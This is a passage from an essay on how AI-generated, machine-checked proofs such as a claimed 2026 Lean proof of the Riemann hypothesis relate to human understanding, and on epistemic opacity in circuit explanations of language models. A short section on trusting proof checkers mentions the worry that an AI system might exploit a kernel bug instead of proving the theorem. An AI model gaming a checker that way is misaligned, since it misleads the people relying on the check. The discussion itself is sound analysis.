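In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof in which a program checks every step, including those people had previously worked through by hand. This left hardly any doubt about the theorem, but it did not explain why four colours are enough. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubt. He thought people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true.

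Gonthier started from a proof whose plan mathematicians already knew. In November 2026, mathematicians became sure of the Riemann hypothesis, a much more famous result, through a proof that nobody had read.

### How a proof assistant works

Gonthier used a proof assistant, a program for writing mathematics in a formal language. A formal proof includes every step, even those an ordinary proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in. Each step applies a fixed rule, so a computer can check the proof without understanding the ideas.

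In Lean, the most popular proof assistant today, every statement is a type, as in a programming language, and a proof of the statement is a piece of code with that type. For instance, a proof of "if P and Q, then Q and P" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. To check it, Lean works out the type of what the function returns and compares it with "Q and P". Longer proofs work the same way, and most build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

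Much of Lean's software only helps people find proofs. As Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, a small program called the kernel has to check every proof before Lean accepts it. It therefore doesn't matter whether the proof came from a professor or a language model, or how long it is.

Machine checking is most useful when referees can't check a proof themselves. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. His paper ran to 339 pages, with about 3 gigabytes of computer files. Riehl writes in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* that after four years, 12 referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't check all the computer calculations. Hales started a project called Flyspeck to write out the whole proof formally, and the team finished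 in 2014.

In September 2026 one of Anthropic's models formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. The model followed a 1995 exposition of the original proof, according to *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog Xena by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been working on the same task. Like Gonthier's and Hales's formalisations, this one added certainty to an argument that experts already understood.

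### What people still have to trust

Anyone who relies on a formal proof has to trust the proof checker's kernel. In 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, and some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has never seen an AI system try this without being told to.

Running several checkers written by different people offers some protection, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Another protection is a proof that a checker is sound. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. Relying on this proof still means assuming that the set theory is consistent and that the compiler and other supporting software work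 correctly. Con-ron, a translation of the checker into a second programming language, reduces the risk from the software.

A checker also can't tell whether a formal statement means what people take it to mean. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard argues that AI-written Lean code needs testing before anyone relies on it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists Buzzard's four questions:

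- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Programs can do most of the work on the other questions, but only a person who knows the subject can judge whether the two statements match.

Mismatches do occur. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon, Buzzard estimates that in about 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper. (OpenAI had not said otherwise.)

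A written proof and a formal one can also reach the same theorem by different arguments. OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came with both a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres cites work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the two don't correspond. The Lean proof therefore gives no assurance about the argument people read.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

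For complex numbers s with real part greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The Riemann zeta function has a standard extension to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x log x, which is close to the best possible bound.

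On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It covers the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation to related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He released a four-page announcement and the Lean code, but no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

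Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, had accepted it. Two programs confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* well before there was a proof. In words, Mathlib's version is:

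For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, … and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with the release, so people had to examine them afresh. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and shows that two of them need a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros that lie elsewhere, and would be false with "greater than or equal to" instead. Anyone who wants to know what Alpöge proved therefore has to read twenty-odd of the 17 million lines and the definitions they use.

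### How long the proof is

Alpöge said in his announcement that he was not posting a written version because it was more than 250,000 pages long. Three days later, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he called the figure a "joke". He had apparently taken it from the Lean code to get as large a number as possible, and the paper was really about 60,000 pages long. The figure is consistent with this explanation, since 17 million lines of Lean at 68 lines a page would fill 250,000 pages.

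Alpöge also guessed that most of the material was unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted two editions of a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. The table gives the time one person working 40 hours a week without holidays would need to read each version.

| Version | Lines | At ten seconds a line | At one minute a line |
|---|---|---|---|
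| Original | 17 million | 23 years | 136 years |
| Shortened, readable edition | 300,000 | 21 weeks | 2.4 years |
| Shortened, compact edition | 76,000 | 5 weeks | 32 weeks |

Ten seconds is enough to read a line but seldom enough to see why it follows. At one minute a line, a reader could not survey the original proof step by step within a working life, but could survey either of the shorter versions. The edition intended for readers is about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest version of an explanation need not be the easiest to follow.

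There is also an outline. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into 14 components and describes the main argument roughly as follows:

1. Certain combinations of sums over the primes up to x stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε), for any small ε, throughout stretches from Y to Y^(3/2) with Y as large as one likes.
2. A zero with real part above 1/2 would eventually violate that bound, so there is none.
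3. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, so they all lie on it.

Experts can see how the hypothesis follows from the bound. The bound itself is the hard part. It depends on chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that carry certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with three AI systems, reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. So a mathematician can learn the plan of the proof quite quickly and still have little idea why its most important step works.

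### What the proof is worth

McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard in *After the heroes* as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Some philosophers conclude that mathematicians should ask for more than a mechanically checked proof. In *After Math*, written after the Navier–Stokes result, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a mechanical check can satisfy, from an intelligible one, which requires ideas that people can grasp, discuss and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas that made the theorem true. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible, so De Toffoli and Duede do not count a certified answer alone as a solution.

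After Alpöge's announcement, De Toffoli and Duede returned to the subject in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that proofs have served as justification because people could share and understand them. A mathematician could in principle check a proof alone, without taking anybody's word for it. With the Riemann proof, anyone can rerun the checkers and so doesn't have to take Alpöge's word, but does have to trust software. Whether that is enough to call it a proof depends partly on how "proof" is defined. Teller held that a proof can be too long for anyone to survey, so he would presumably have said it is enough. De Toffoli and Duede's stronger point is that certainty about a theorem doesn't supply the ideas mathematicians hoped to get from proving it.

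*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a widespread view that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal, human understanding. Proofs become a worse proxy if software can produce them without that understanding. Sanderson would give academic credit for explanations that show how someone could have arrived at an idea.

Terence Tao treats understanding as a later stage of the same work. Alpöge and his collaborators announced two other results, both in fluid dynamics, on the day of the Riemann proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks all three by how "digested" they are. The Euler proof is readable. The Navier–Stokes proof has a clear strategy but still needs to be written up properly. The Riemann proof is the least digested. In a lecture that summer, which McBurnett quotes, Tao included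 exposition, refereeing and publication in digestion, along with the search for a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". He considered this search the most valuable part.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that digestion might work like understanding a computer program. Letovsky's doctoral research in the 1980s used a program that searched other programs for familiar patterns and replaced each one with a call to a named routine, which was meant to make them shorter and easier to understand. A proof can likewise become shorter if its author uses concepts from a shared library or defines a new one for a recurring argument. An AI system that doesn't introduce such definitions may produce a proof that is much harder to read than necessary. Letovsky offers length as a possible measure of comprehensibility but allows that there may be others, as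 the two editions of the Riemann proof also suggest.

A correct proof can be worth having even before anyone understands it. Number theorists have proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation is true, and the ones that need only what Alpöge proved no longer depend on an assumption. People who study the proof also know they aren't wasting effort on a false argument.

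A readable proof can still be wrong. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page attempt at the same theorem that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found that 293 statements were false as printed and that one step was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge this danger, citing Jaffe and Quinn's complaint that an important insight with incomplete proofs can hold up a field.

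People can also improve a correct proof. Sernau and colleagues could rewrite Alpöge's proof freely because the checkers would reveal any mistake, and Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition passed. According to McBurnett, the company Axiom extended the method to further number systems within ten days, though the extension so far assumes three published theorems. Alpöge predicted in an announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the argument would soon become far simpler. People still need to understand the proof, but these examples suggest that they can sometimes do so faster if they establish the result first.

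### What understanding a proof adds

Avigad explains what is missing in terms of abilities rather than a feeling of insight. In his view, understanding a piece of mathematics means having abilities such as finding similar proofs, recognising when a method applies and solving new problems. Justifying every step of a proof is one of these abilities.

One of Avigad's examples concerns numbers that are the sum of two squares, such as 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². The product of two such numbers is always another one. Someone can prove this by multiplying out both sides of

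(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

The check takes a minute and leaves no doubt, but the formula seems to come from nowhere.

Another proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is (a + bi)(a − bi), which equals a² + b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the product of two sums of two squares is also a norm, and therefore a sum of two squares.

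A reader of this proof can do more, such as find both ways to write 65 = 5 × 13 as a sum of two squares. Since 5 is the norm of 2 + i and 13 is the norm of 3 + 2i, multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, so 65 = 4² + 7². But 3 − 2i also has norm 13, and multiplying 2 + i by 3 − 2i gives 8 − i, so 65 = 8² + 1². The two proofs make the theorem equally certain, but only the one with norms makes it easy to see where the second answer comes from.

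Avigad's account also allows for partial understanding. A mathematician who can derive the Riemann hypothesis from the bound on sums over primes but can't say why the bound holds understands part of Alpöge's proof. The argument from size is about what one person can understand, but Avigad's account also applies to communities and AI systems, so some of the relevant abilities could exist in Claude or be spread across several people.

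Avigad thinks much depends, for a reader, on how the material is organised. He compares a mathematician to a worker assembling a machine, who keeps a few parts on the table and fetches others from nearby shelves or a warehouse. If the machine is modular, the worker can build one module at a time without crowding the table. Dividing a proof into self-contained results similarly limits how much a reader has to think about at once. Even a length of seventeen million lines need not stop a reader who can rely on short statements of what most of the lines establish.

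### Why no checker can do this for circuits

Readers can rely on each lemma in a formal proof because the proof assistant's kernel has checked that it follows from what came before. A summary of part of a circuit, such as "these heads suppress the repeated name", has no such guarantee.

Lean can certify Alpöge's proof because the theorem has an exact statement and the rules of inference are fixed. To certify that 26 heads perform indirect object identification, researchers would first have to specify which sentences count, what activity replaces the heads outside the circuit and how closely the outputs must match. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on such choices. Labels such as "responds to names" would also need exact definitions. Researchers can prove some precise claims about networks, but these usually establish much less than a circuit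 explanation is meant to.

Putting off understanding is riskier for a circuit explanation than for a machine-checked proof. If a computer had verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read, mathematicians could use the result and work out later why it is true. Tests never settle so completely whether a circuit explanation is correct, so people who rely on one they don't understand may be relying on a mistake.

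Shortening a circuit explanation is also riskier than shortening a machine-checked proof. When Sernau and colleagues cut the Riemann proof to less than 0.5% of its length, the checkers confirmed that it still proved the same theorems. Researchers who shorten a circuit have no such check, and the faithfulness score can even rise when they leave out something important, as it did for the smaller IOI circuit.

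## Humphreys' essential epistemic opacity applied to circuits

In the mid-1940s, about thirty years before Appel and Haken published their proof, scientists began running simulations on electronic computers that involved computations nobody could follow. Many sciences now depend on such simulations. The philosopher Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls them "epistemically opaque", meaning roughly that their users can't know everything that matters about how a result came about.

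People now often apply the idea to AI, but Humphreys' definitions fit a large network much better than a circuit explanation. The idea seems to help the argument from size, since someone who can't know all the parts of an explanation presumably can't take it in as a whole.

### Two kinds of opacity

Humphreys had already discussed opacity in a 2004 book, which Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, quotes. Many simulations are opaque, Humphreys wrote there, since "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". The 2009 article contains two more general definitions:

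- A process is epistemically opaque to X at a time t if and only if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements".
- A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if and only if knowing all these elements is "impossible, given the nature of X".

A process happens over time. San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that an equation or a stored program isn't opaque in this sense, although running it may be. For a language model, the process is the computation from prompt to output. An attribution graph also describes a process, the computation in the local replacement model.

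In Humphreys' definitions, X is usually a person, and a process can be opaque to one person but not to another. X's "nature" includes limits that training can't remove, such as the human lifespan. Only the weaker definition mentions a time. A student may find a process opaque in September and know all its relevant elements by June, whereas essential opacity is permanent. Both definitions are strict, because someone who knows 19,999 of 20,000 relevant elements still doesn't know all of them.

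According to Humphreys, which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process. Even for a single process, people may disagree about which elements are relevant. One mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to include.

Humphreys was replying to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations pose hardly any new problems for philosophy. In Humphreys' view, philosophers had always assumed that people carry out science. In a simulation, a computer gets from the theory to the result in more steps than any person or group could reproduce. People then have to judge methods that exceed their abilities, which Humphreys calls the "anthropocentric predicament".

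Dividing a computation among many people doesn't make it essentially opaque. Schliesser's post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes the mathematical tables that Prony's team calculated during the French Revolution. Each human computer needed to understand only one small step, but a leading mathematician could, in principle, check the whole process.

With unlimited time and paper, a person could also repeat the arithmetic in a computer simulation. Humphreys dismisses this possibility as a fantasy and thinks philosophers of science should consider what people can do in practice. A weather forecast, for example, is useless if it is finished after the weather it predicts. "Impossible" in the definition of essential opacity must therefore mean impossible for people with ordinary lifespans.

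### Reducing opacity by simplifying

Most philosophers treat opacity as something a process either has or lacks. San Pedro argues that it comes in degrees and that people can reduce it, using the example of a pendulum. If a pendulum of length L hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, its motion follows

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

This equation has no solution in terms of ordinary functions, so people usually have a computer approximate the motion in many small steps. But when the angle is small, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Putting θ in its place gives an equation that a student can solve on paper. For a pendulum released at angle θ₀, the solution is

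θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

A person can follow every step of solving the simplified equation on paper, so expert knowledge has replaced an opaque process with a transparent one. Someone might object that this isn't a computer simulation. San Pedro replies that simulation, broadly understood, includes choosing and simplifying the model, but also considers the more worrying possibility that the opacity has only moved into the expert knowledge behind the simplification.

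Attribution graphs depend on a similar simplification, because researchers freeze the attention patterns. For the pendulum, though, the size of the error is known. The simple formula gives the period to within 0.2% when the pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side, and a period about 15% too short when it swings 90 degrees. Nobody has a comparable rule for how much a prompt can change before an attribution graph stops being accurate.

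### Knowing every step without insight

Beisbart finds it unclear what X has to know about an element. X might have to know that the element exists, what it does, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct. Durán and Formanek had proposed that X must be able to survey the steps as a justification of the result, an idea they took from Tymoczko's account of proof.

Beisbart thinks that knowing and checking every computation in a simulation isn't enough to make it transparent, and imagines a super-scientist called Susan who has done both. Susan knows that a variable exceeded 0.8 at one step and 1 at the next, but she may not see that the earlier value is the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to work out what would have happened if one step had gone differently. Beisbart therefore defines opacity as the difficulty average scientists have in knowing *and understanding*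 why a simulation produced an outcome, when they have built it and run it for the first time.

Susan's case is a problem for anyone who wants to base the argument from size on Humphreys' definitions. The definitions are about knowing the relevant elements, while the argument is about using them to understand the behaviour. A person could know all the relevant elements of a circuit and still not understand the behaviour it explains, or understand that behaviour fairly well without knowing them all.

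### Where opacity comes from

Humphreys attributes essential opacity to a person's limits. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from those limits nor changes with them. Error nodes may be an example, since a reader with a perfect memory and a thousand years to study them would learn no more from them than anyone else. To learn more, researchers would need a better transcoder.

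In *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, Newman (2015) attributes the opacity of software to the way people write it. Nobody can check every path a large program might take, but this isn't necessary if its programmers divided it into manageable parts. Newman cites a study of one large system in which defects that spanned several parts took over 20 times as many changes to fix as defects in a single part, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release. On this view, climate models become opaque when programmers keep adding quick fixes they don't fully understand, not through size alone.

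Nobody divides a neural network's work into parts in this way. Training adjusts all the weights together, and a feature may affect thousands of others. Newman's argument gives some reason to build networks differently. Draye and colleagues made GPT-2's attention simpler by retraining it, which is some evidence that this can work. But building networks differently doesn't help people who need to explain a network already in use.

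Opacity can also affect some kinds of knowledge and not others. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes knowing which algorithm a system follows, knowing how its code carries out the algorithm, and knowing what happened when the code ran on particular hardware and data. Some philosophers, including Durán and Formanek, argue that scientists can gain knowledge from an opaque simulation if it is reliable.

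### How long it would take to check everything

A critic who calls a circuit explanation opaque may mean the network or the explanation, which would take very different amounts of time to check. Ameisen and colleagues used 30 million features to describe Claude 3.5 Haiku, while a large pruned graph might have 20,000 edges. The table is based on the assumption that a person spends one minute on each item. For an edge, this would mean reading the labels at both ends and judging whether the connection makes sense.

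| What the person checks | Items | Without a break | At 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges in a pruned graph | 20,000 | 333 hours | 8 weeks |
| Possible edges before pruning, ten-token prompt | over 1 million | 2 years | 8 years |
| Features in Haiku's transcoder | 30 million | 57 years | 240 years |
| Possible pairs of those features | 450 trillion | 860 million years | 3.6 billion years |

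One person can therefore check the pruned graph step by step. The graph is opaque to someone who has just opened it, but human nature does not prevent them from doing the work needed to check it.

One could object that Humphreys' definition requires X to know all the elements at the same time, and most people would have forgotten the first edge by the time they reached the last. This isn't a problem if written notes count as part of what a person knows. If they don't, a person would have to memorise the graph, which would be extremely hard but perhaps not impossible, since people have recited tens of thousands of digits of pi from memory. Either way, the graph doesn't seem to be *essentially* opaque.

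The figure of 57 years for the features is less decisive than it looks. One person working full time would need 240 years at a minute per feature, but only 40 years at ten seconds per feature. A thousand people spending a minute on each could check them all in about three months. The connections put the network out of one person's reach. Most pairs of features probably don't matter, but if only one pair in a million did, checking those would still take one person 3,600 years of full-time work. Haiku is therefore essentially opaque to any individual, assuming that its features and their connections are the relevant elements.

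A single run of the network is harder to classify. On a ten-token prompt, about 2,350 features are active, and someone could look at each of them within a week. Looking at the edges would take eight years or more. Even then, the person would lack the information about attention and inactive features that the graph leaves out.

The network's essential opacity doesn't carry over to a pruned graph of it. The argument from size therefore can't simply rely on that opacity to reach its conclusion, but this doesn't show that the graph gives anyone understanding. After eight weeks studying the edges, a researcher may, like Susan, be able to say what each edge does but not what would happen if three features in the middle of the graph became inactive.

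The researcher could run the network with those features switched off. Beisbart considers the same suggestion for simulations and replies that running them again takes too much computing time. One low-resolution climate model needed about four hours of processor time for each simulated month, so a century would take 200 days. This reply doesn't apply to a small language model, which takes seconds to run. But a researcher who always has to run the network to find out what it will do gets little from the circuit.

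### Who decides which elements are relevant

Humphreys' definitions concern only the relevant elements. If nearly all of Haiku's features are irrelevant to a certain behaviour, then a graph of twenty nodes might contain everything relevant to it, and the behaviour would not be opaque to a person who knew those twenty. A good explanation could then remove opacity by leaving out the irrelevant features. This fits the usual aim of mechanistic explanation, which Rabiza describes as finding the "functionally relevant components" of a network.

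Choosing which elements count as relevant can settle in advance whether a network is opaque. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the idea that networks are black boxes, on the grounds that people know their mechanism because they designed and built them. If the design contains all the relevant elements, networks are transparent to their builders. But the same design trained on different text would produce a model that behaves differently, so knowing the design isn't enough to explain a particular behaviour.

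Beisbart raises a similar difficulty about simulations. Large elements, such as working out the state of the climate on a given date, are clearly relevant, but there may be few enough for a scientist to know them all. If the elements are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. The same choice arises for the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small. A person can learn the circuit's seven classes of heads but not the model's 124 million weights.

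Climate scientists can choose sensible units because they wrote the equations and know what each variable stands for. Beisbart thinks they can fairly easily know an explanation at that level, which consists of the starting conditions, the equations and the fact that the program solves them well enough. Nobody has equivalent equations for a trained network, and much of interpretability research is an attempt to work out what the network's internal activity stands for. Boge and Grünke's *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* also treats the opacity of deep learning separately from the opacity that complexity causes in simulations.

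So researchers have to decide what is relevant before they understand the circuit, for instance when they choose a pruning threshold. In the invented verb circuit, the usual threshold removed the influence of the nearest noun. That is reasonable for explaining why the network got "The keys on the table" right, but the nearest noun is one of the most relevant elements for predicting when the network will make mistakes. A researcher who has never seen the noun's effect may not think to ask about it.

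Interventions offer a way around this opacity, because a researcher can switch a component off and see whether the output changes without knowing what the component does. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads this way. But each test checks only one thing, and their circuit was still incomplete. It is therefore always a hypothesis that a short explanation contains all the relevant elements. If the hypothesis is wrong, the reader may think the behaviour has become transparent when part of it is still hidden.

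Sometimes a list of components doesn't include what the reader needs to understand. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer following every molecule in a glass of water. Scientists would have a mountain of computer tape and no obvious way to find turbulence in it. Deleting the less important molecules wouldn't reveal turbulence, because it isn't one of the molecules. If language models do add numbers by means of a helix, a graph of separate addition features has the same problem, and pruning it can't supply the new description the reader needs.

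### Tracing the cause of a failure

Schliesser's March 2026 essay gives a more practical account of opacity than Humphreys' definitions. It concerns whether the person responsible for a decision can survey the steps in time, and treats this as a trade-off between the value of the result and the effort of surveying it. An accident investigator with six months can use a graph that takes 333 hours to check, but an engineer who has to approve a model's output within a minute can't. Creel objects to Humphreys' emphasis on speed, because people can examine a calculation after it has finished. The objection seems right if the aim is to understand the calculation, but not if someone has to act on the result immediately.

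Schliesser's June essay is about accidents. Engineers learn from them by reverse engineering, working back from visible effects to hidden causes. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this purpose, and investigators reassemble the wreckage in hangars. When a language model contributes to a failure, people may be able to see how its output did so without being sure which instructions or internal states led to that output, so they learn less from the failure. Schliesser notes that language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder and wonders whether one is possible at a reasonable cost.

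Investigators of language models have one advantage over air crash investigators, who can't rerun the crash. If a company has kept the model, the prompt and a record of the random choices, investigators can repeat the computation and change one thing at a time. They can also draw an attribution graph of the run that went wrong. Schliesser's worry is most serious when the cause lies in something the graph doesn't explain, as with Haiku's refusal of the scrambled malware request.

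Investigators don't always need to find the cause of a crash. Schliesser quotes the philosopher and turbine specialist George Smith, writing with Jed Buchwald, as saying that being unable to rule out a factor can be reason enough to guard against it. A circuit explanation could be similarly useful if it narrowed the possible causes to a few, even if nobody could say which was responsible. But those few would have to include the real cause, so the question of relevance comes up again.

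Tools for reducing opacity can also add to it. Schliesser's March essay takes an example from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A ruler who can't observe a whole population appoints officials, whose work is also hard to observe, and anyone appointed to monitor the officials creates the same difficulty again. Circuit researchers do something similar when they train a transcoder to interpret a network, and sometimes use a language model to label its features. Although a researcher can check every edge of a pruned graph, nobody can check the whole transcoder that produced it, so researchers have to intervene in the original network to find out whether the graph's features are the right ones.

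## Whether understanding requires taking in the whole explanation

Suppose a researcher, Nora, has a correct attribution graph that explains why a language model continued "The keys that the nurses left on the table" with "are". The graph has 200 nodes and 4,000 edges. Nora can open any node to see what its feature responds to and which nodes feed into it, but she can't picture all 200 together. If premise 3 of the argument from size is true, the graph gives her no understanding of why the model produced "are".

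Philosophers mostly agree that Nora needs more than a correct explanation, because people can learn one by rote. Jonathan Lear, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes Aristotle to hold that fully knowing a thing requires grasping its cause. Philosophers today disagree about what grasping involves, and their answers lead to different conclusions about Nora.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* separates understanding why something happened, such as why a house burnt down, from understanding a whole subject. Nora wants the first kind, but her graph is large enough to be a subject in its own right, so accounts of the second kind are relevant too. (Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, proposes a way to reduce the second kind to the first.)

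### Grasping how everything fits together

Jonathan Kvanvig's account of understanding a subject comes closest to premise 3. In a 2003 book, Kvanvig wrote that such understanding requires grasping the "coherence-making relationships in a large and comprehensive body of information". According to DePaul and Grimm, Kvanvig sets a similar condition on understanding why something is so. A person has to see how a belief connects with their other beliefs, and the connection has to be real.

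The edges of Nora's graph are relationships of this sort, and she can grasp any one of them. If she has to grasp all 4,000 together, she can't meet the condition. But one of Kvanvig's own examples suggests a weaker requirement. In it, someone has learned about the Comanche dominance of the southern plains of North America, which lasted about two centuries, and can correctly answer any question about it. Such a person answers each question by recalling what is relevant and seeing how it fits together, without holding the whole history in mind at once.

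On that reading, Nora's problem is that she doesn't yet know the graph well enough, since she has to look up nearly every answer. After months of work she might be able to answer from memory, even if she had never pictured the whole graph.

### Abilities that a large graph makes harder

Alison Hills (2016) treats understanding why as a set of abilities. On this view, Nora must be able to follow someone else's explanation of why the model chose "are", put it in her own words, and reason from the cause to the result and back. She must also be able to do this in similar cases, where the cause or the result is slightly different.

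Nora can do much of this despite the size of the graph. She can follow a colleague's explanation of it a few nodes at a time, and she can say that features for a plural subject outweighed features for the nearest noun. Working out what happens in similar cases is harder. If "keys" becomes "key", she can trace the consequences from that word. If "nurses" and "table" change as well, she has three sets of consequences to trace, and they may interact anywhere in the graph. Her ability declines as the cases become less similar, but she doesn't lose it as soon as she can no longer picture every node.

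It is less clear whether Nora may use her software. In *Understanding*, Sullivan argues that the relevant abilities are the cognitive ones found in ordinary knowledge, not practical know-how. If so, being quick with the graph viewer helps Nora only if she learns something about the model by using it. Stuart's view in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* is probably more permissive. Stuart applies it to AI-assisted science and counts skills that help a person achieve some aim, provided the person is responsible for having them.

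De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, also treats understanding as an ability, in this case to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory must be intelligible, and De Regt counts it as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. The theory needn't be true, and Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, likewise denies that understanding requires accuracy.

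*Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) gives the example of a very simple model that researchers used for nearly three decades to decode arm movements from brain activity. In the model, each neuron has a preferred direction of movement, and its firing rate falls along a cosine curve as the movement turns away from that direction. Anyone can see without calculating that a neuron preferring rightward movement will fire least when the arm moves left. Researchers now think the model's assumptions are false. Later decoders predict movements better but are harder to reason about without calculating.

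Chirimuuta also discusses a thought experiment by two neuroscientists, Gao and Ganguli, who imagine a model of a brain circuit accurate down to the ion channels. If simulating the model were the only way to find out what it predicts, they would hesitate to say that anyone understands how the circuit produces behaviour. Nora would be in the same position if she had to run the language model to answer every question.

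Nora doesn't always have to take in the whole explanation to understand it. De Regt's criterion excludes exact calculation, but it seems to allow looking up what a node does. With the graph open, Nora can tell that weakening the features for "keys" would make "are" less likely. She probably can't tell whether weakening twelve features scattered across the graph would change the choice to "is". By this criterion, the graph is partly intelligible to her.

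Falling short of the criterion doesn't prove that Nora fails to understand, either. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* describes the criterion as only a sufficient condition and adds that intelligibility depends crucially on scientists' skills. De Regt and Dieks say in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003) that intelligibility can also change over time. Researchers who have spent years with attribution graphs may find Nora's easy to reason about.

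Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013) restricts the relevant abilities to mental ones. On this account, a person understands something if they could make small changes to their mental representation of it and draw useful inferences from the modified version. Nora therefore would not show understanding just by switching off a node on the screen, but she would if she could imagine the node inactive and work out what follows. She can manage small changes like this one.

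Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, objects that this is too easy to satisfy. Someone could invent a detailed story in which Indian elephants descend from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the ocean, and manipulate it skilfully without understanding how elephants evolved. A related danger for Nora is that a neat story about her graph could give her an unwarranted feeling of understanding.

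### Understanding that grows part by part

Wilkenfeld later proposed a different account in *Understanding as Compression*. On this account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation.

The idea comes from Wilkenfeld's experience of teaching logic. Students who have just crammed for an exam may recite more facts than their teacher can, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps. Wilkenfeld hasn't memorised the derivation but can reconstruct it from a few rules and strategies. A fellow graduate student once memorised an entire proof for an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step in the middle.

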